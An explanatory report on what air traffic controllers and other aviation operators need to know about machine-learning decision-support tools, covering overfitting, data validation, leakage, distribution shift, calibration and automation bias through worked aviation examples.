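# Machine-learning literacy for operators of AI decision-support tools in safety-critical work

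## The question, and what operators do with these tools

Machine-learning literacy is general knowledge of how developers build and test machine-learning models and how those models fail. A machine-learning model is a function whose parameters developers have fitted to example data, whereas conventional software follows rules that an engineer wrote. Air traffic controllers, airline dispatchers and other licensed staff now receive advice from such models through decision-support tools, which provide information or recommendations but leave the decision to a person. That person, the operator, is usually responsible for the result. There is no settled view in aviation of how much an operator must understand about the model before using the tool.

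The question is usually asked in the form given by two working air traffic controllers, Marc Baumgartner in Geneva and Stathis Malakis in Greece. In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article for *HindSight*, the safety magazine of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, they listed seven topics and asked whether controllers should understand them before receiving digital assistants in the operations room. They thought most controllers would need a good deal of teaching first.

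| Topic on the 2023 list | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Overfitting | Fitting the peculiarities of the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers |
| Bias-variance trade-off | The tension between error from a model too simple for the task and error from one too sensitive to its particular training data |
| Data validation | Checking that data are correct, complete and representative of the intended use |
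| Feature engineering | Choosing and transforming the inputs, for example turning raw wind readings into headwind along a route |
| Hyper-parameter selection | Choosing the settings that training does not itself adjust, such as the number of layers in a neural network |
| Explainability | The capacity of a system to give people usable information on how it produced an output |
| Limitations of data-driven models | Weak performance in situations that the example data did not cover |

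The list includes both development choices and problems that arise in use. Developers finish feature engineering and hyper-parameter selection before the tool reaches the operations room, and a controller on duty can neither inspect nor change those choices. However, a controller may encounter a poor explanation, or traffic unlike anything in the example data, during any shift.

Two years later, the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) repeated the list almost word for word in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025). IFATCA also asked whether such training should be mandatory and stated that controllers currently receive only informal training on the subject. The passage making these points cites Malakis and Baumgartner, so the two statements amount to one observation by well-placed practitioners. Neither text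 surveys training schools.

The word "formal" matters because these occupations are licensed. In the European Union, Regulation 2015/340 covers the licensing of controllers and Regulation 1178/2011 covers aircrew. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has listed both in connection with its work on AI. A controller's licence carries ratings, each for a kind of service. Malakis, for example, holds ratings for tower, procedural approach and radar approach work. A unit endorsement authorises the controller to work a particular position at a particular unit, so someone who moves from one control centre to another needs a new endorsement. The nearest equivalent for pilots is the type rating, which permits them to fly a given type of aircraft.

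### How developers train, tune and test a model

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning includes a worked example of predicting how fast an aircraft will climb. A rule-based predictor might look up the aircraft type in a performance table, correct for wind and temperature, and return a climb rate. If the answer is wrong, an engineer can find the table entry or equation responsible.

To build a learned predictor, developers collect past flights. Each supplies a set of inputs x (type, level, wind and so on) and the climb rate y that the aircraft actually achieved. They choose a function f with adjustable parameters θ and measure how far its outputs lie from the recorded answers, for instance by the average squared error over n flights:

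cost(θ) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

An algorithm then changes θ step by step to reduce the cost. This is called supervised learning because every example comes with a known answer, or label.

A low error on the flights used for training is weak evidence that a model will predict new flights well, so developers divide their data before they begin. With 100,000 past climbs, they might use 70,000 as the training set, to fit the model's parameters. They usually train several candidate models with different hyper-parameters, score each on another 15,000 climbs (the tuning set) and keep the best. Engineers often call the tuning set the "validation set", which is confusing because it has nothing to do with data validation. The best model's score on the tuning set tends to overstate how good it is, because the model was chosen for that score and the score is partly luck. Developers therefore leave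 the remaining 15,000 climbs, the test set, untouched until the end, and use them to estimate performance on new traffic.

Controllers know the principle from their own training. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the five-month basic course at NATS, the British air navigation service provider. Trainees practise on about thirty simulator exercises, and the college withholds the examination exercises until the day of the examination. A candidate who had rehearsed them could pass without showing any ability to handle unfamiliar traffic. When the researchers put software agents through a version of the course, they also kept the examination exercises back as a hidden test set.

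How developers split the data into training and test sets also matters. Flights on the same day share the same weather, so if developers divide them at random between the two sets, the test will be easier than real use. Setting aside whole days or months for testing is a stricter check. A figure such as "95 per cent accurate" describes a tool's performance on a particular test set, so an operator can sensibly ask which airspace, season and traffic that set covered.

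Testing also has to reveal things about machine-learning systems that reading the rules would reveal about conventional software. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives the example of a neural network with thousands of weights. Each weight does simple arithmetic, but engineers cannot trace it back to any higher-level requirement.

### Whether a tool goes on learning in service

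Some machine-learning systems change their behaviour as new data arrive, but this is a poor guide to the tools a controller or pilot is likely to meet. Baumgartner and Malakis used this trait to distinguish machine learning from automation, which they described as more static, and many people share their view.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. It treats learning AI as a research topic because nobody can check each version before use. EASA's 2024 guidance likewise covers only models that are frozen by the time of approval. Developers may still retrain a model on data gathered in service and release a new version, but under the FAA's approach each new version goes through safety assurance again.

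Rejecting a frozen model's bad suggestion does not change the model. A controller who overrides the same poor advice ten times should expect to see it again until someone reports the fault and the developers release a correction. A frozen model's performance can still vary as traffic changes.

### Tools in service and on trial

Most tools that air traffic controllers use today predict flight paths and warn of possible conflicts between aircraft but don't propose what to do about them, according to Carvell and colleagues. Much of the new machine learning is for the staff who manage the flow of traffic rather than the controllers who talk to aircraft.

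The largest recent case is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which the FAA launched on 21 September 2026. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes a limited first release around the capital that uses some 200 data streams and is meant to cut delays, not improve safety. Traffic managers use it. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the head of the company that built SMART says that controllers still separate aircraft and that a person decides whether to accept each recommendation. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers already use the same company's Flyways tool. The US controllers' union says in a statement in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART. It would not comment on SMART's effect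 on the workforce.

COAST is closer to the radar screen. EUROCONTROL's *AI for the European Aviation Network* presents it as a service to airports. Its models, fitted to an airport's own weather and flight history, give approach and tower controllers target distances between arriving aircraft. EUROCONTROL says that having to retrain the models at each airport remains a constraint. Another European tool, ASTRA, predicts where traffic will become too complex and proposes remedies. CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, lists a 2026 paper on ASTRA's real-time validation, which puts the tool at the trial stage.

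There are fewer examples for pilots so far. The nearest is ACAS X, a set of standards for the airborne system that tells pilots to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. According to the FAA, it replaces hand-designed logic with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. The standards are evidence that manufacturers are allowed to build equipment this way, but not of how many airliners carry it. ACAS X is also an awkward example of decision support, because procedures require pilots to follow its instructions at once in all but exceptional circumstances. An assistant that suggests the next radio frequency leaves the pilot a real choice, but EASA's concept paper includes it as an illustration for guidance, not as a product in service.

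EASA sorts all such systems by who decides and who acts:

- At Level 1 the person takes every decision and carries out every action. The system augments what the person perceives (1A) or helps in choosing a course of action (1B).
- At Level 2 the system can also select and carry out actions, while the person oversees it and can override it at any time. The division of tasks follows a preset pattern (2A) or shifts as the work proceeds (2B).
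- At Level 3 the system has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or no person involved (3B).

In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for automated analysis with no link to a decision. The draft third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, extends the guidance to Level 3. Decision-support tools belong at Level 1. Under IFATCA's policy, AI may support but not replace a controller's decision, which would keep controllers' tools at that level.

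### From reading the output to reporting a fault

An approach controller's screen might show a spacing figure of 4.2 nautical miles between two arrivals. To read this output, the controller has to know whether the figure is a legal minimum, a target that already includes a margin, or a forecast of the gap at the runway threshold. A controller who mistakes one for another will misjudge the spacing even when the model is right.

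The controller next checks the tool's output against other information, such as the speeds on the radar or a pilot's report of the wind. The value of the check depends on where that information comes from. If the flight plan lists the wrong aircraft type, and both the tool and the label on the screen take the type from the flight plan, they will agree even though the type is wrong. To recognize this problem, the controller needs to know which data feed that particular tool, which a general course in machine learning could not teach.

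The controller then accepts or rejects the figure. How carefully they can check it first depends largely on how much time they have. SMART is for planning hours, days or even weeks ahead, and FAA staff and local facility managers are supposed to review its suggestions before anyone acts on them, according to FedScoop. A controller spacing arrivals may have a few seconds. IFATCA also expects that a controller who overrides advice and then loses separation will in practice bear the liability.

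Operators sometimes need to stop using the tool and revert to manual work. IFATCA's policy is that controllers must always be able to manage their airspace safely when tools fail. The International Civil Aviation Organization's competency framework, which IFATCA quotes, divides this ability into noticing that equipment has degraded, judging the effect, and following the procedure for degraded operation. Noticing is the hard part with a learned model, because a bad output can look exactly like a good one and nothing alerts the operator to the failure.

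The operator's last task is to file a report. A useful report gives the time, what the screen showed, what the controller did and why. EASA's framework calls for systems to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation, but a recording of inputs and outputs will not contain the controller's reason for rejecting a figure. If the model is frozen, the report is also the operator's only way to get the fault corrected.

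### Appropriate reliance and automation bias

Appropriate reliance means accepting the tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An operator can therefore make two kinds of error, and reducing one can increase the other. Some invented figures illustrate this trade-off.

Suppose a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100. An operator rejects three of the five wrong suggestions, and her own plan works nine times in ten, so she rescues 2.7 cases on average. She also rejects 5 per cent of the good suggestions and loses about half a case because her own plan sometimes fails. Her total is about 97, compared with 95 for the tool alone. A more suspicious colleague, whose own plans work equally often, catches the same three errors but rejects 30 per cent of the good suggestions and loses 2.85 cases. His total is slightly below 95, so he would have done better to accept every suggestion.

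In general, with p for the share of advice that is right, r for the share of wrong advice the operator rejects, s for the share of right advice the operator rejects, and q for the chance that the operator's own plan works, a person improves on blind acceptance only if

(1 − p) · r · q > p · s · (1 − q)

The calculation leaves out a lot. The tool and the operator may both fail in difficult traffic, so that q falls just where it matters. The errors also differ in severity, since rejecting an efficient route wastes fuel, while accepting an unsafe one can bring two aircraft too close. Still, the calculation shows why a course could leave decisions worse than before if it only made operators warier, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

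Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a controller to act on a wrong suggestion that the radar picture contradicts, or to overlook a conflict because no alert sounded. Omissions of the second kind deserve at least as much attention with present-day tools, since most of them warn and predict without recommending anything, and the operator has no advice to reject when a warning fails to appear. EASA notes that operators may also trust a system's outputs too little, as well as too much.

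## Overfitting, the bias-variance trade-off and data validation, with air traffic examples

The climb-rate predictor in EASA's concept paper came from a project at EUROCONTROL's Network Manager, the unit that matches traffic to available airspace across Europe. The unit's systems predict each flight's path and recompute it when the flight plan changes or the aircraft deviates. They make roughly 300 million computations a day, according to EASA. Dispatchers, controllers and flow managers use the predictions. The existing software takes climb and descent rates from BADA, an aircraft performance database. The project team replaced that step with a neural network fitted to past flights.

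Climb and descent are the hardest phases to predict, according to *Online Learning for Ground Trajectory Prediction* (2012), because performance varies between aircraft and weather affects them. Approach controllers depend on accurate information about vertical movement to keep aircraft apart. An error of 250 ft/min in predicted vertical speed that lasts four minutes puts an aircraft 1,000 ft from its predicted level, and 1,000 ft is the usual vertical separation between airliners.

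### Overfitting, and a test that can hide it

Suppose a climb predictor has a typical error of 120 ft/min on the flights used to train it and 330 ft/min on flights from the following month (both figures are invented). EASA calls the difference, here 210 ft/min, the generalisation gap:

G = |E_out − E_in|

E_in is the error on the training data, and E_out is the error to expect in operation. Some gap between them is normal, but a large one often means that the model has overfitted: it has enough adjustable parameters to reproduce chance patterns in the training flights that will not recur, such as one airline's heavy departures on one windy afternoon.

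EASA wants developers to put a limit on the gap. One classical limit, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

G < √{ [d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)] / n }

where n is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the family of models is. More data tightens the limit and more flexibility loosens it. For neural networks, however, EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. Developers then have to rely on a large test set, so it matters a great deal how they choose it.

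The EUROCONTROL team had about 370 million samples from January 2018 to September 2020 and set aside a random 5 per cent for the test. The team calculated a climb rate for each band of altitude, so each flight produced several samples. At 30,000 flights a day, the period had about 30 million flights, or some twelve samples per flight. If the team drew the test set sample by sample, as seems likely from EASA's description, nearly every test sample had neighbouring samples from the same climb in the training set. A model can do well on such a test by filling in gaps in climbs it was trained on, which it can't do for future flights.

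Day of the year is one of the network's ten inputs, so the network could also learn to associate a particular date with slow climbs. If the test set came from the same dates, this association could improve the test score without showing that the network can predict climbs on other dates.

Two studies of other transport data indicate how large the effect can be. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted the fuel consumption of a Canadian icebreaker from 3.88 million records taken one second apart. They scored their models by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. With a random split, two flexible models scored 0.99 and 0.98. When the researchers trained the same kinds of model on earlier records and tested them on later ones, the scores fell to −0.36 and −0.10, worse than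 guessing the average. Simple linear models scored higher with the split by time than with the random split. A physics formula also outperformed every tuned version of the flexible models that used the same inputs.

The effect was smaller for flight delays. *Aeolus* (2025), which presents a dataset of delays, scores models by the chance that they rate a delayed flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one. Guessing would score 0.5. Random splitting raised the score by 0.057 on average. One neural network's score rose from 0.600 to 0.645, which increased its apparent advantage over guessing by nearly half. Its accuracy stayed at 69 per cent, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

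Neither result applies directly to climb rates. Ship records taken one second apart are nearly identical, so the icebreaker is an extreme case. Later data can also differ because conditions have changed (distribution shift), so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

The EUROCONTROL network may also have had too much data to overfit badly. Its six hidden layers and ten inputs imply about half a million weights, and it had hundreds of millions of samples. EASA notes that special measures against overfitting may be unnecessary when data far outnumber parameters. But the samples come from only about 1,000 days, so they contain only about 1,000 examples of anything that all flights on a day share, such as the weather pattern.

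The team also replayed three days of 2020 traffic to measure the network's improvement across Europe. The average improvement was 6.1 per cent for 10 August, 5.5 per cent for 14 February and 4.6 per cent for 18 December. Only the December day falls after the training period, so it is the only one of the three that resembles real use. It also shows the smallest gain, although a single day is weak evidence.

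A controller on duty cannot measure overfitting, because the screen does not show the training error and a single bad prediction can have many causes. Knowing about overfitting is useful earlier, when someone presents the tool and quotes an accuracy figure, because the controller can then ask whether the test days came after the training days.

### Bias, variance and noise

Developers can reduce overfitting by choosing a simpler model, but a simpler model may miss real patterns. The bias-variance decomposition describes this trade-off.

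Let g be the average climb rate of all flights with the same inputs. An individual flight climbs at y = g + ε, where ε is its own departure from that average, with standard deviation σ. Now imagine that developers retrain the model many times, each time on a different sample of past flights. The prediction f varies from one version to the next around an average f̄. Then

E[(y − f)²] = (g − f̄)² + E[(f − f̄)²] + σ²

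or, in words, expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise. The cross-terms disappear because ε averages zero and has nothing to do with which flights were in the training sample, while the deviations of f around its own average cancel out.

In this example, a model has a bias of 150 ft/min, a standard deviation of 100 ft/min across retrained models, and noise of 200 ft/min. The squares are 22,500, 10,000 and 40,000, which add up to a mean squared error of 72,500. The square root is about 269 ft/min. The table compares this model with a simpler and a more flexible one. All the figures are invented.

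| Model | Bias (ft/min) | Standard deviation across retrained models (ft/min) | Noise (ft/min) | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square error (ft/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler: one climb rate per aircraft type | 250 | 40 | 200 | 104,100 | 323 |
| The model above | 150 | 100 | 200 | 72,500 | 269 |
| More flexible: many inputs and parameters | 50 | 260 | 200 | 110,100 | 332 |

The simpler model hardly changes when developers retrain it, but it makes the same mistakes every time. The flexible model is nearly right when averaged over many retrained versions, but any one version may be badly wrong, and the operations room gets only one. EASA tells developers to consider this trade-off when they choose a type of model. It allows them to pick a simpler model with more bias if it still meets the performance requirements, since simpler models are easier to explain and may cope better with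 new data.

Bias often comes from something the model leaves out. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (2026) reports that two of its methods generally predicted descents less accurately than climbs. It attributes this to the methods not modelling procedural constraints, which descents depend on heavily. If a procedure makes every arrival level off at the same point, a model without information about it will tend to err in the same direction there each time.

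The noise term is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Alligier, Gianazza and Durand explain in *Machine Learning Applied to Airspeed Prediction During Climb* that take-off mass and the speed the crew intends to fly are key to predicting a climb. Many airlines treat both as commercially sensitive, and ground systems do not receive them. In *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation*, the safety case for the EUROCONTROL model, Krastev (2021) adds two other factors, controllers' clearances and differences between forecast and actual weather. If supplying the mass and intended speed halved the noise variance in the example, the typical error would fall from 269 to 229 ft/min. Adding more past flights with the same inputs could not reduce the noise.

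This part of the decomposition matters most at the working position. A controller who has just stopped an aircraft's climb at flight level 200 has information that the model lacks. She should trust her clearance over a prediction made without it, and she can do so with a list of the tool's inputs and no knowledge of statistics.

Controllers can also notice bias at work, but only as a pattern over several flights. Suppose the tool predicts one aircraft type's climb rate 150 ft/min too low, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 ft/min. Nearly a quarter of those flights will still climb more slowly than predicted, so a controller can learn very little from one flight. Over ten flights, the noise in the average shrinks to about 63 ft/min (200/√10), and an error of 150 ft/min becomes easier to notice. A controller who notices it should file a report. Krastev proposes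 monitoring the service's correctness by counting reported and investigated cases of wrong output over twelve months, and that count would miss a bias that nobody reports.

The same safety case assumes that consecutive wrong predictions for different flights "cannot occur", because testing would reveal such a design fault before the tool entered service. This is a strong assumption, because bias makes predictions wrong in the same direction for one departure after another, and pre-release tests cannot reveal a bias that begins when an airport later introduces a new procedure.

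Controllers cannot see variance during a shift because they work with one fixed version of the model. They may notice it when a new version predicts some flights differently, including flights that the old version predicted well.

Safety assessors need to be careful with the terms "bias" and "variance", because EASA's checks on the selected model define them differently from the bias-variance decomposition. EASA measures bias as the mean error on the training data and variance as the spread of that error. An overfitted model can pass both checks, because its training errors can average zero and hardly vary. Retraining on resampled data, which the concept paper recommends separately, comes closer to measuring variance in the textbook sense.

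### Data validation, step by step

No choice of model makes up for bad data. EASA makes the applicant, the organisation seeking approval for the system, responsible for checking the data. For a climb predictor, this work has five parts.

**Correctness** requires each record to match what happened. A garbled altitude reply can make an aircraft seem to jump 1,000 ft between two radar sweeps five seconds apart, which implies a climb of 12,000 ft/min. The EUROCONTROL team removed samples with unrealistic rates, about 0.1 per cent of the 400 million. EASA gives the cut-off as 1,000 ft/min, presumably by mistake, since airliners routinely climb faster than that. Removing samples can also discard real data, because a lightly loaded business jet may climb at a rate that looks like a radar fault.

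**Completeness.** The data have to cover all the conditions in which people will use the tool. If a mountain hides low-flying aircraft from the radar, the first few thousand feet of every departure from a nearby airport may be missing. One remedy that EASA mentions is to fill a gap with the average value, but this would give those departures the climb rate of an ordinary flight somewhere else. To find gaps, developers can divide the data into cells, for example by aircraft type, altitude band and temperature, and count the samples in each. The EUROCONTROL team argued that its data were complete because they covered three years and came from an archive that thousands of people use every day, but such data can still have empty cells. The project followed EASA's 2021 guidance, which came out before the paper that describes the cell count.

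**Representativeness.** The data also have to contain conditions in the right proportions. The last months of the training period fell in the pandemic, when there was much less traffic and controllers probably interrupted fewer climbs. The team also removed "yo-yo" flights, which climb and descend several times, because they made the model worse. If the test set left them out as well, the accuracy figure does not cover them, although they still occur in service. Developers can compare the training data with recent traffic using a statistical test such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

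**Labelling.** The team calculated this network's label, the climb rate, from recorded positions and smoothed it with a five-point moving average. Smoothing removes radar jitter, but it can distort the label. If an aircraft climbs at 2,000 ft/min and then levels off abruptly, the smoothed record shows 1,600, 1,200, 800 and 400 ft/min around the change, a gradual slowing that never took place. The label also reflects how fast aircraft climbed under the clearances they had, which may be well below what they could have managed. An aircraft asked to expedite its climb may therefore be able to climb faster than the network predicts.

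**Leakage between training and test data.** Leakage occurs when training or testing draws on information that will not be available in real use. It can happen without duplicate records, as *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) points out in its study of small drones. Having samples from the same flight in both sets is sufficient. EASA's minimum condition for safety-related systems, that the test set share no data point with the other sets, is therefore not enough to prevent leakage. It would be safer to keep all samples from a flight in the same set.

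Information can leak between the training and test sets even when the data are split by date. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, lists several ways this can happen, including averaging windows that cross the boundary between the sets and choices that developers make after looking at the test results. The EUROCONTROL team may have made such a choice. According to EASA, the team chose its error measure for training because it "appears to give the best results on the test set". If the wording is exact, the team used the test set to make a design choice, and the final score is no longer fully independent.

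The right way to split the data sometimes depends on what the tool is for. A random split of repeated observations puts the same units in both the training and test sets, which *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) treats as a distinct form of leakage. In the climb data, the units are individual aircraft, and the aircraft's registration is one of the network's inputs. Most of these aircraft will fly again, so testing on them is reasonable if the tool will serve the same fleet. The test would be too easy for judging how well the tool handles a new airline.

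Operators cannot carry out these checks from a working position, but controllers can help developers before release. Someone who works the sector will recognise that a cluster of level-offs at flight level 140 reflects a standing agreement with the next unit, not a radar fault. During a shift, operators are responsible for the live data, such as the aircraft type in the flight plan. Krastev also expects staff to keep checking whether the computed paths look realistic, as they do today.

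### Feature engineering and hyper-parameter selection

The EUROCONTROL team began with about 40 candidate inputs. It ranked them by scrambling one input at a time across the flights and measuring how much worse the predictions became. It also found that an airport's latitude and longitude worked better than its code name. The published list of ten inputs includes the airline, aircraft type, registration and airports. It leaves out take-off mass and wind, although the team had calculated wind relative to the aircraft as a candidate. It also includes the climb rate from the older flight-plan calculation, which ranked second in importance for climbs. The new prediction is therefore partly a correction of the old one, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

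Developers also have to choose inputs that will be available when the tool is used. Chittamuru and colleagues found that 89 to 90 per cent of their ship model's predictions were within 15 per cent of the true value when it used speed through the water. Only speed over ground is available before departure, and the share fell to 83 per cent when the model used that instead.

The hyper-parameters included the number and size of the network's layers, which the team chose by trying several designs. An operator needs only the list of inputs from all this.

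### Who can act on which concept

Most of the terms describe work that developers and safety assessors do. The last column applies to the climb-rate example and would need rewriting for another tool.

| Concept | Who can act on it | Plain-language fact for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Developers reduce it; safety assessors check the test | An accuracy figure from the same period as the training data is probably too good. Ask whether the test days came later. |
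| Bias | Developers correct it; operators report it | One miss means little. Report repeated errors in the same direction for the same kind of flight. |
| Variance | Developers | A new version may be wrong about flights that the old one predicted well. |
| Noise | Developers, by adding inputs; operators, by using what they know | The prediction leaves out the aircraft's weight and the clearance you have just given. |
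| Correctness of data | Developers for past data; operators for live data | A wrong aircraft type in the flight plan gives a wrong climb rate. Get the plan corrected. |
| Completeness and representativeness | Developers, with advice from local controllers | Be more careful with rare aircraft types, new airports and flights that climb and descend repeatedly. |
| Labelling | Developers | The figure reflects how similar flights climbed under past clearances, not the most this aircraft can do. |
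| Leakage | Developers and safety assessors | Nothing to do on shift. The question about test dates covers the main risk. |
| Feature engineering | Developers | Learn which inputs the tool uses. Agreement with the older calculation is not an independent check. |
| Hyper-parameter selection | Developers | None |

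## How a tool fails in use, and what an operator can notice

A frozen model can become less accurate after release because the conditions around it change. Airlines buy new aircraft, planners move routes and receivers break down.

### Changes in routes, weather and aircraft

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Sometimes the inputs change, as when a heatwave brings temperatures higher than any in the training data. In other cases the inputs look the same but the right answer changes. If planners introduce a level-off at flight level 100, a departure will have the same aircraft type, airline and airport as before but will climb differently. Software that checks for unusual inputs won't detect this change, but a controller who attended the briefing on the new routes will already know about it.

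| Change | Why the model errs | What the screen shows | Cue for the controller | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New route structure | It predicts climbs under the old procedure | A smooth climb through the new level-off | The date of the airspace change; misses at the same point on flight after flight | Plan from the published procedure and report the misses |
| Unusual weather | Few training flights met such heat, wind or storms | An ordinary figure | The weather briefing and pilots' reports; many flights off in the same direction | Add margin and ask pilots what climb rate they can manage |
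| New aircraft type | The training data had no flights of that type, and the software may substitute another | An ordinary figure, perhaps with no mark of the substitution | The type on the radar label | Disregard the prediction and ask the pilot |

A shift can also affect people who never see the tool. Some models forecast how many arrivals an airport can handle, and flow managers use such forecasts to decide how many departures to hold on the ground. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) warns that shift can make these decisions inefficient or even unsafe. If the forecast is too high, the approach controller may see only the resulting long queue of arrivals hours later.

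The remedy depends on what has changed. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) describes tests of a model that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's position and heading relative to a runway. The researchers degraded the sensor in one test and switched to a new runway in another. The mean squared error rose from 0.17 to 0.771 in one test and 0.885 in the other. A degraded sensor needs replacing, while a new runway calls for retraining that gives more weight to recent images. An operator's report is therefore more useful if it mentions anything else that changed that day.

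### Use outside the operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which developers designed a tool and showed that it works. In an invented example, the domain of an arrival-spacing tool is one landing runway, surface wind below 35 knots and a working wind sensor. If the wind changes and arrivals move to a runway the tool does not cover, it will keep displaying spacing figures to one decimal place unless the software checks for the change. The controller can notice the problem by checking the written list of limits. She should then stop using the figures and space arrivals by the manual procedure.

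Operators cannot check every limit. EASA separates the operational domain, which describes conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain, which describes them in more detail for the machine-learning component. Developers need that detail to select training data and monitor live data. A controller can check the runway and the wind, but a pilot cannot check whether the contrast of a camera image is within limits.

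The stated domain and the training data may also differ. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images with a written domain for camera-based landing and found that only about 64 per cent fell inside it. The opposite mismatch, where conditions are within the stated limits but missing from the training data, matters more to operators because a tool may then perform badly even when they have respected every limit.

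### Corrupted and missing inputs

Many surveillance systems use ADS-B, in which each aircraft broadcasts its own position, which it normally gets from satellite navigation. Jamming blocks the satellite signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. The flight-tracking service Flightradar24 describes an Airbus A321neo flying from Warsaw to Paris whose reported position was inside Kaliningrad. The service worked out the real path by multilateration, which calculates a position from the times at which several ground receivers pick up the same transmission.

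A conflict-prediction tool that relied on the false positions could show a smooth, believable track in the wrong place. The controller can notice the error when the track disagrees with a source that does not depend on satellite navigation, such as radar. She should then disregard the tool's predictions for that aircraft, use radar to separate it from other aircraft, and warn the crew. The crew may be in difficulty too. Aireon's *Observations of trends in GPS anomalies affecting aviation* (2025) lists loss of the airborne collision avoidance system and misleading terrain warnings among the effects of interference.

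Software can check the integrity value in each ADS-B message, which indicates how much the reported position can be trusted. *Locating GNSS Interference Sources using ADS-B with Non-linear Least Squares* shows this value falling to zero for some aircraft near Denver during jamming. But the warning may not reach the tool. According to *Observations of Spoofing* (2026), crowdsourced data services often supply processed rather than raw messages, which can obscure useful information.

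Missing data can be harder to notice than a wrong position. *FlowATC* (2026) presents a model that predicts an aircraft's path from its recent positions. When the history is too short, the software can fill the gap by repeating the earliest position. This is a reasonable design, but the screen may not show that data are missing. The controller can tell only if the display shows how much history the prediction is based on. If there is very little, she can wait for more reports or rely on her own estimate.

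An easily visible fault may do less harm than one that is hard to see. In *Review of ADS-B Data Usage with the Focus on Data Cleaning*, researchers added random noise, slow drift, isolated spikes and gaps to flight data and measured how well models could reconstruct the flight paths. Spikes harmed the reconstructions least. They are also probably the easiest fault for a controller to see, because the aircraft symbol jumps, while a slowly drifting position looks like normal flight.

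An update to another system may also change a tool's inputs. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* compared models for diagnosing breast cancer before and after an update to the ultrasound software that supplied their images. Some models performed well after the update, but others generalised poorly. An upgrade to radar-tracking software could similarly affect a controller's tool. Controllers might not notice the difference, so the provider would need to retest the tool before putting the upgrade into service.

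### Badly calibrated confidence

Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated tool is right about 80 times in 100 when it gives 80 per cent confidence. The table shows invented results for a tool that predicts which of two aircraft will reach a waypoint first.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
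| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| 70% | 200 | 134 | 67% |
| 80% | 250 | 180 | 72% |
| 90% | 250 | 195 | 78% |
| 99% | 100 | 85 | 85% |

The tool is overconfident, especially at the top of the scale. At 99 per cent confidence it should be wrong once in 100 predictions, but it is wrong 15 times. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in row b and N is the total. The result is 7.2 percentage points. The tool still ranks its predictions well, because the more confident ones are right more often.

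Developers who check only how well a model ranks cases can miss errors in its probabilities. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model for thyroid cancer whose ranking score at a new site was close to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet only about 61 patients had the predicted outcome for every 100 that the model's probabilities implied. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports a similar result over a six-year simulation. The ranking score was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 afterwards, but the average daily error in predicted beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A flow manager who added up probabilities to forecast the number of aircraft in a sector could get the total wrong in the same way.

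Poor calibration does not always lead to worse decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on older records from two German hospitals and tested on later years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for acute kidney injury. There was no significant change in ranking or in the net benefit of decisions at the relevant thresholds.

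There is less evidence from air traffic control. Rodrigues and Creen checked the calibration of several risk-forecasting models in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Risk Forecasting in Air Traffic Control*, but they used synthetic data, which cannot show how well the models would be calibrated in live traffic. *FlowATC* used aircraft positions and retrained its model for less frequent reports. Calibration barely changed for near-term predictions, but for predictions further ahead it worsened more than the position errors alone suggested. Controllers therefore have some reason to be more sceptical of high confidence in predictions far ahead.

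A controller can sometimes detect extreme overconfidence. If a tool is right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of two or more errors in 20 predictions is under 2 per cent. For the tool in the table, it is about 82 per cent. The gap between 90 and 78 per cent would take many more cases to detect, and controllers don't keep a tally on shift, but the provider can check for it in recorded data.

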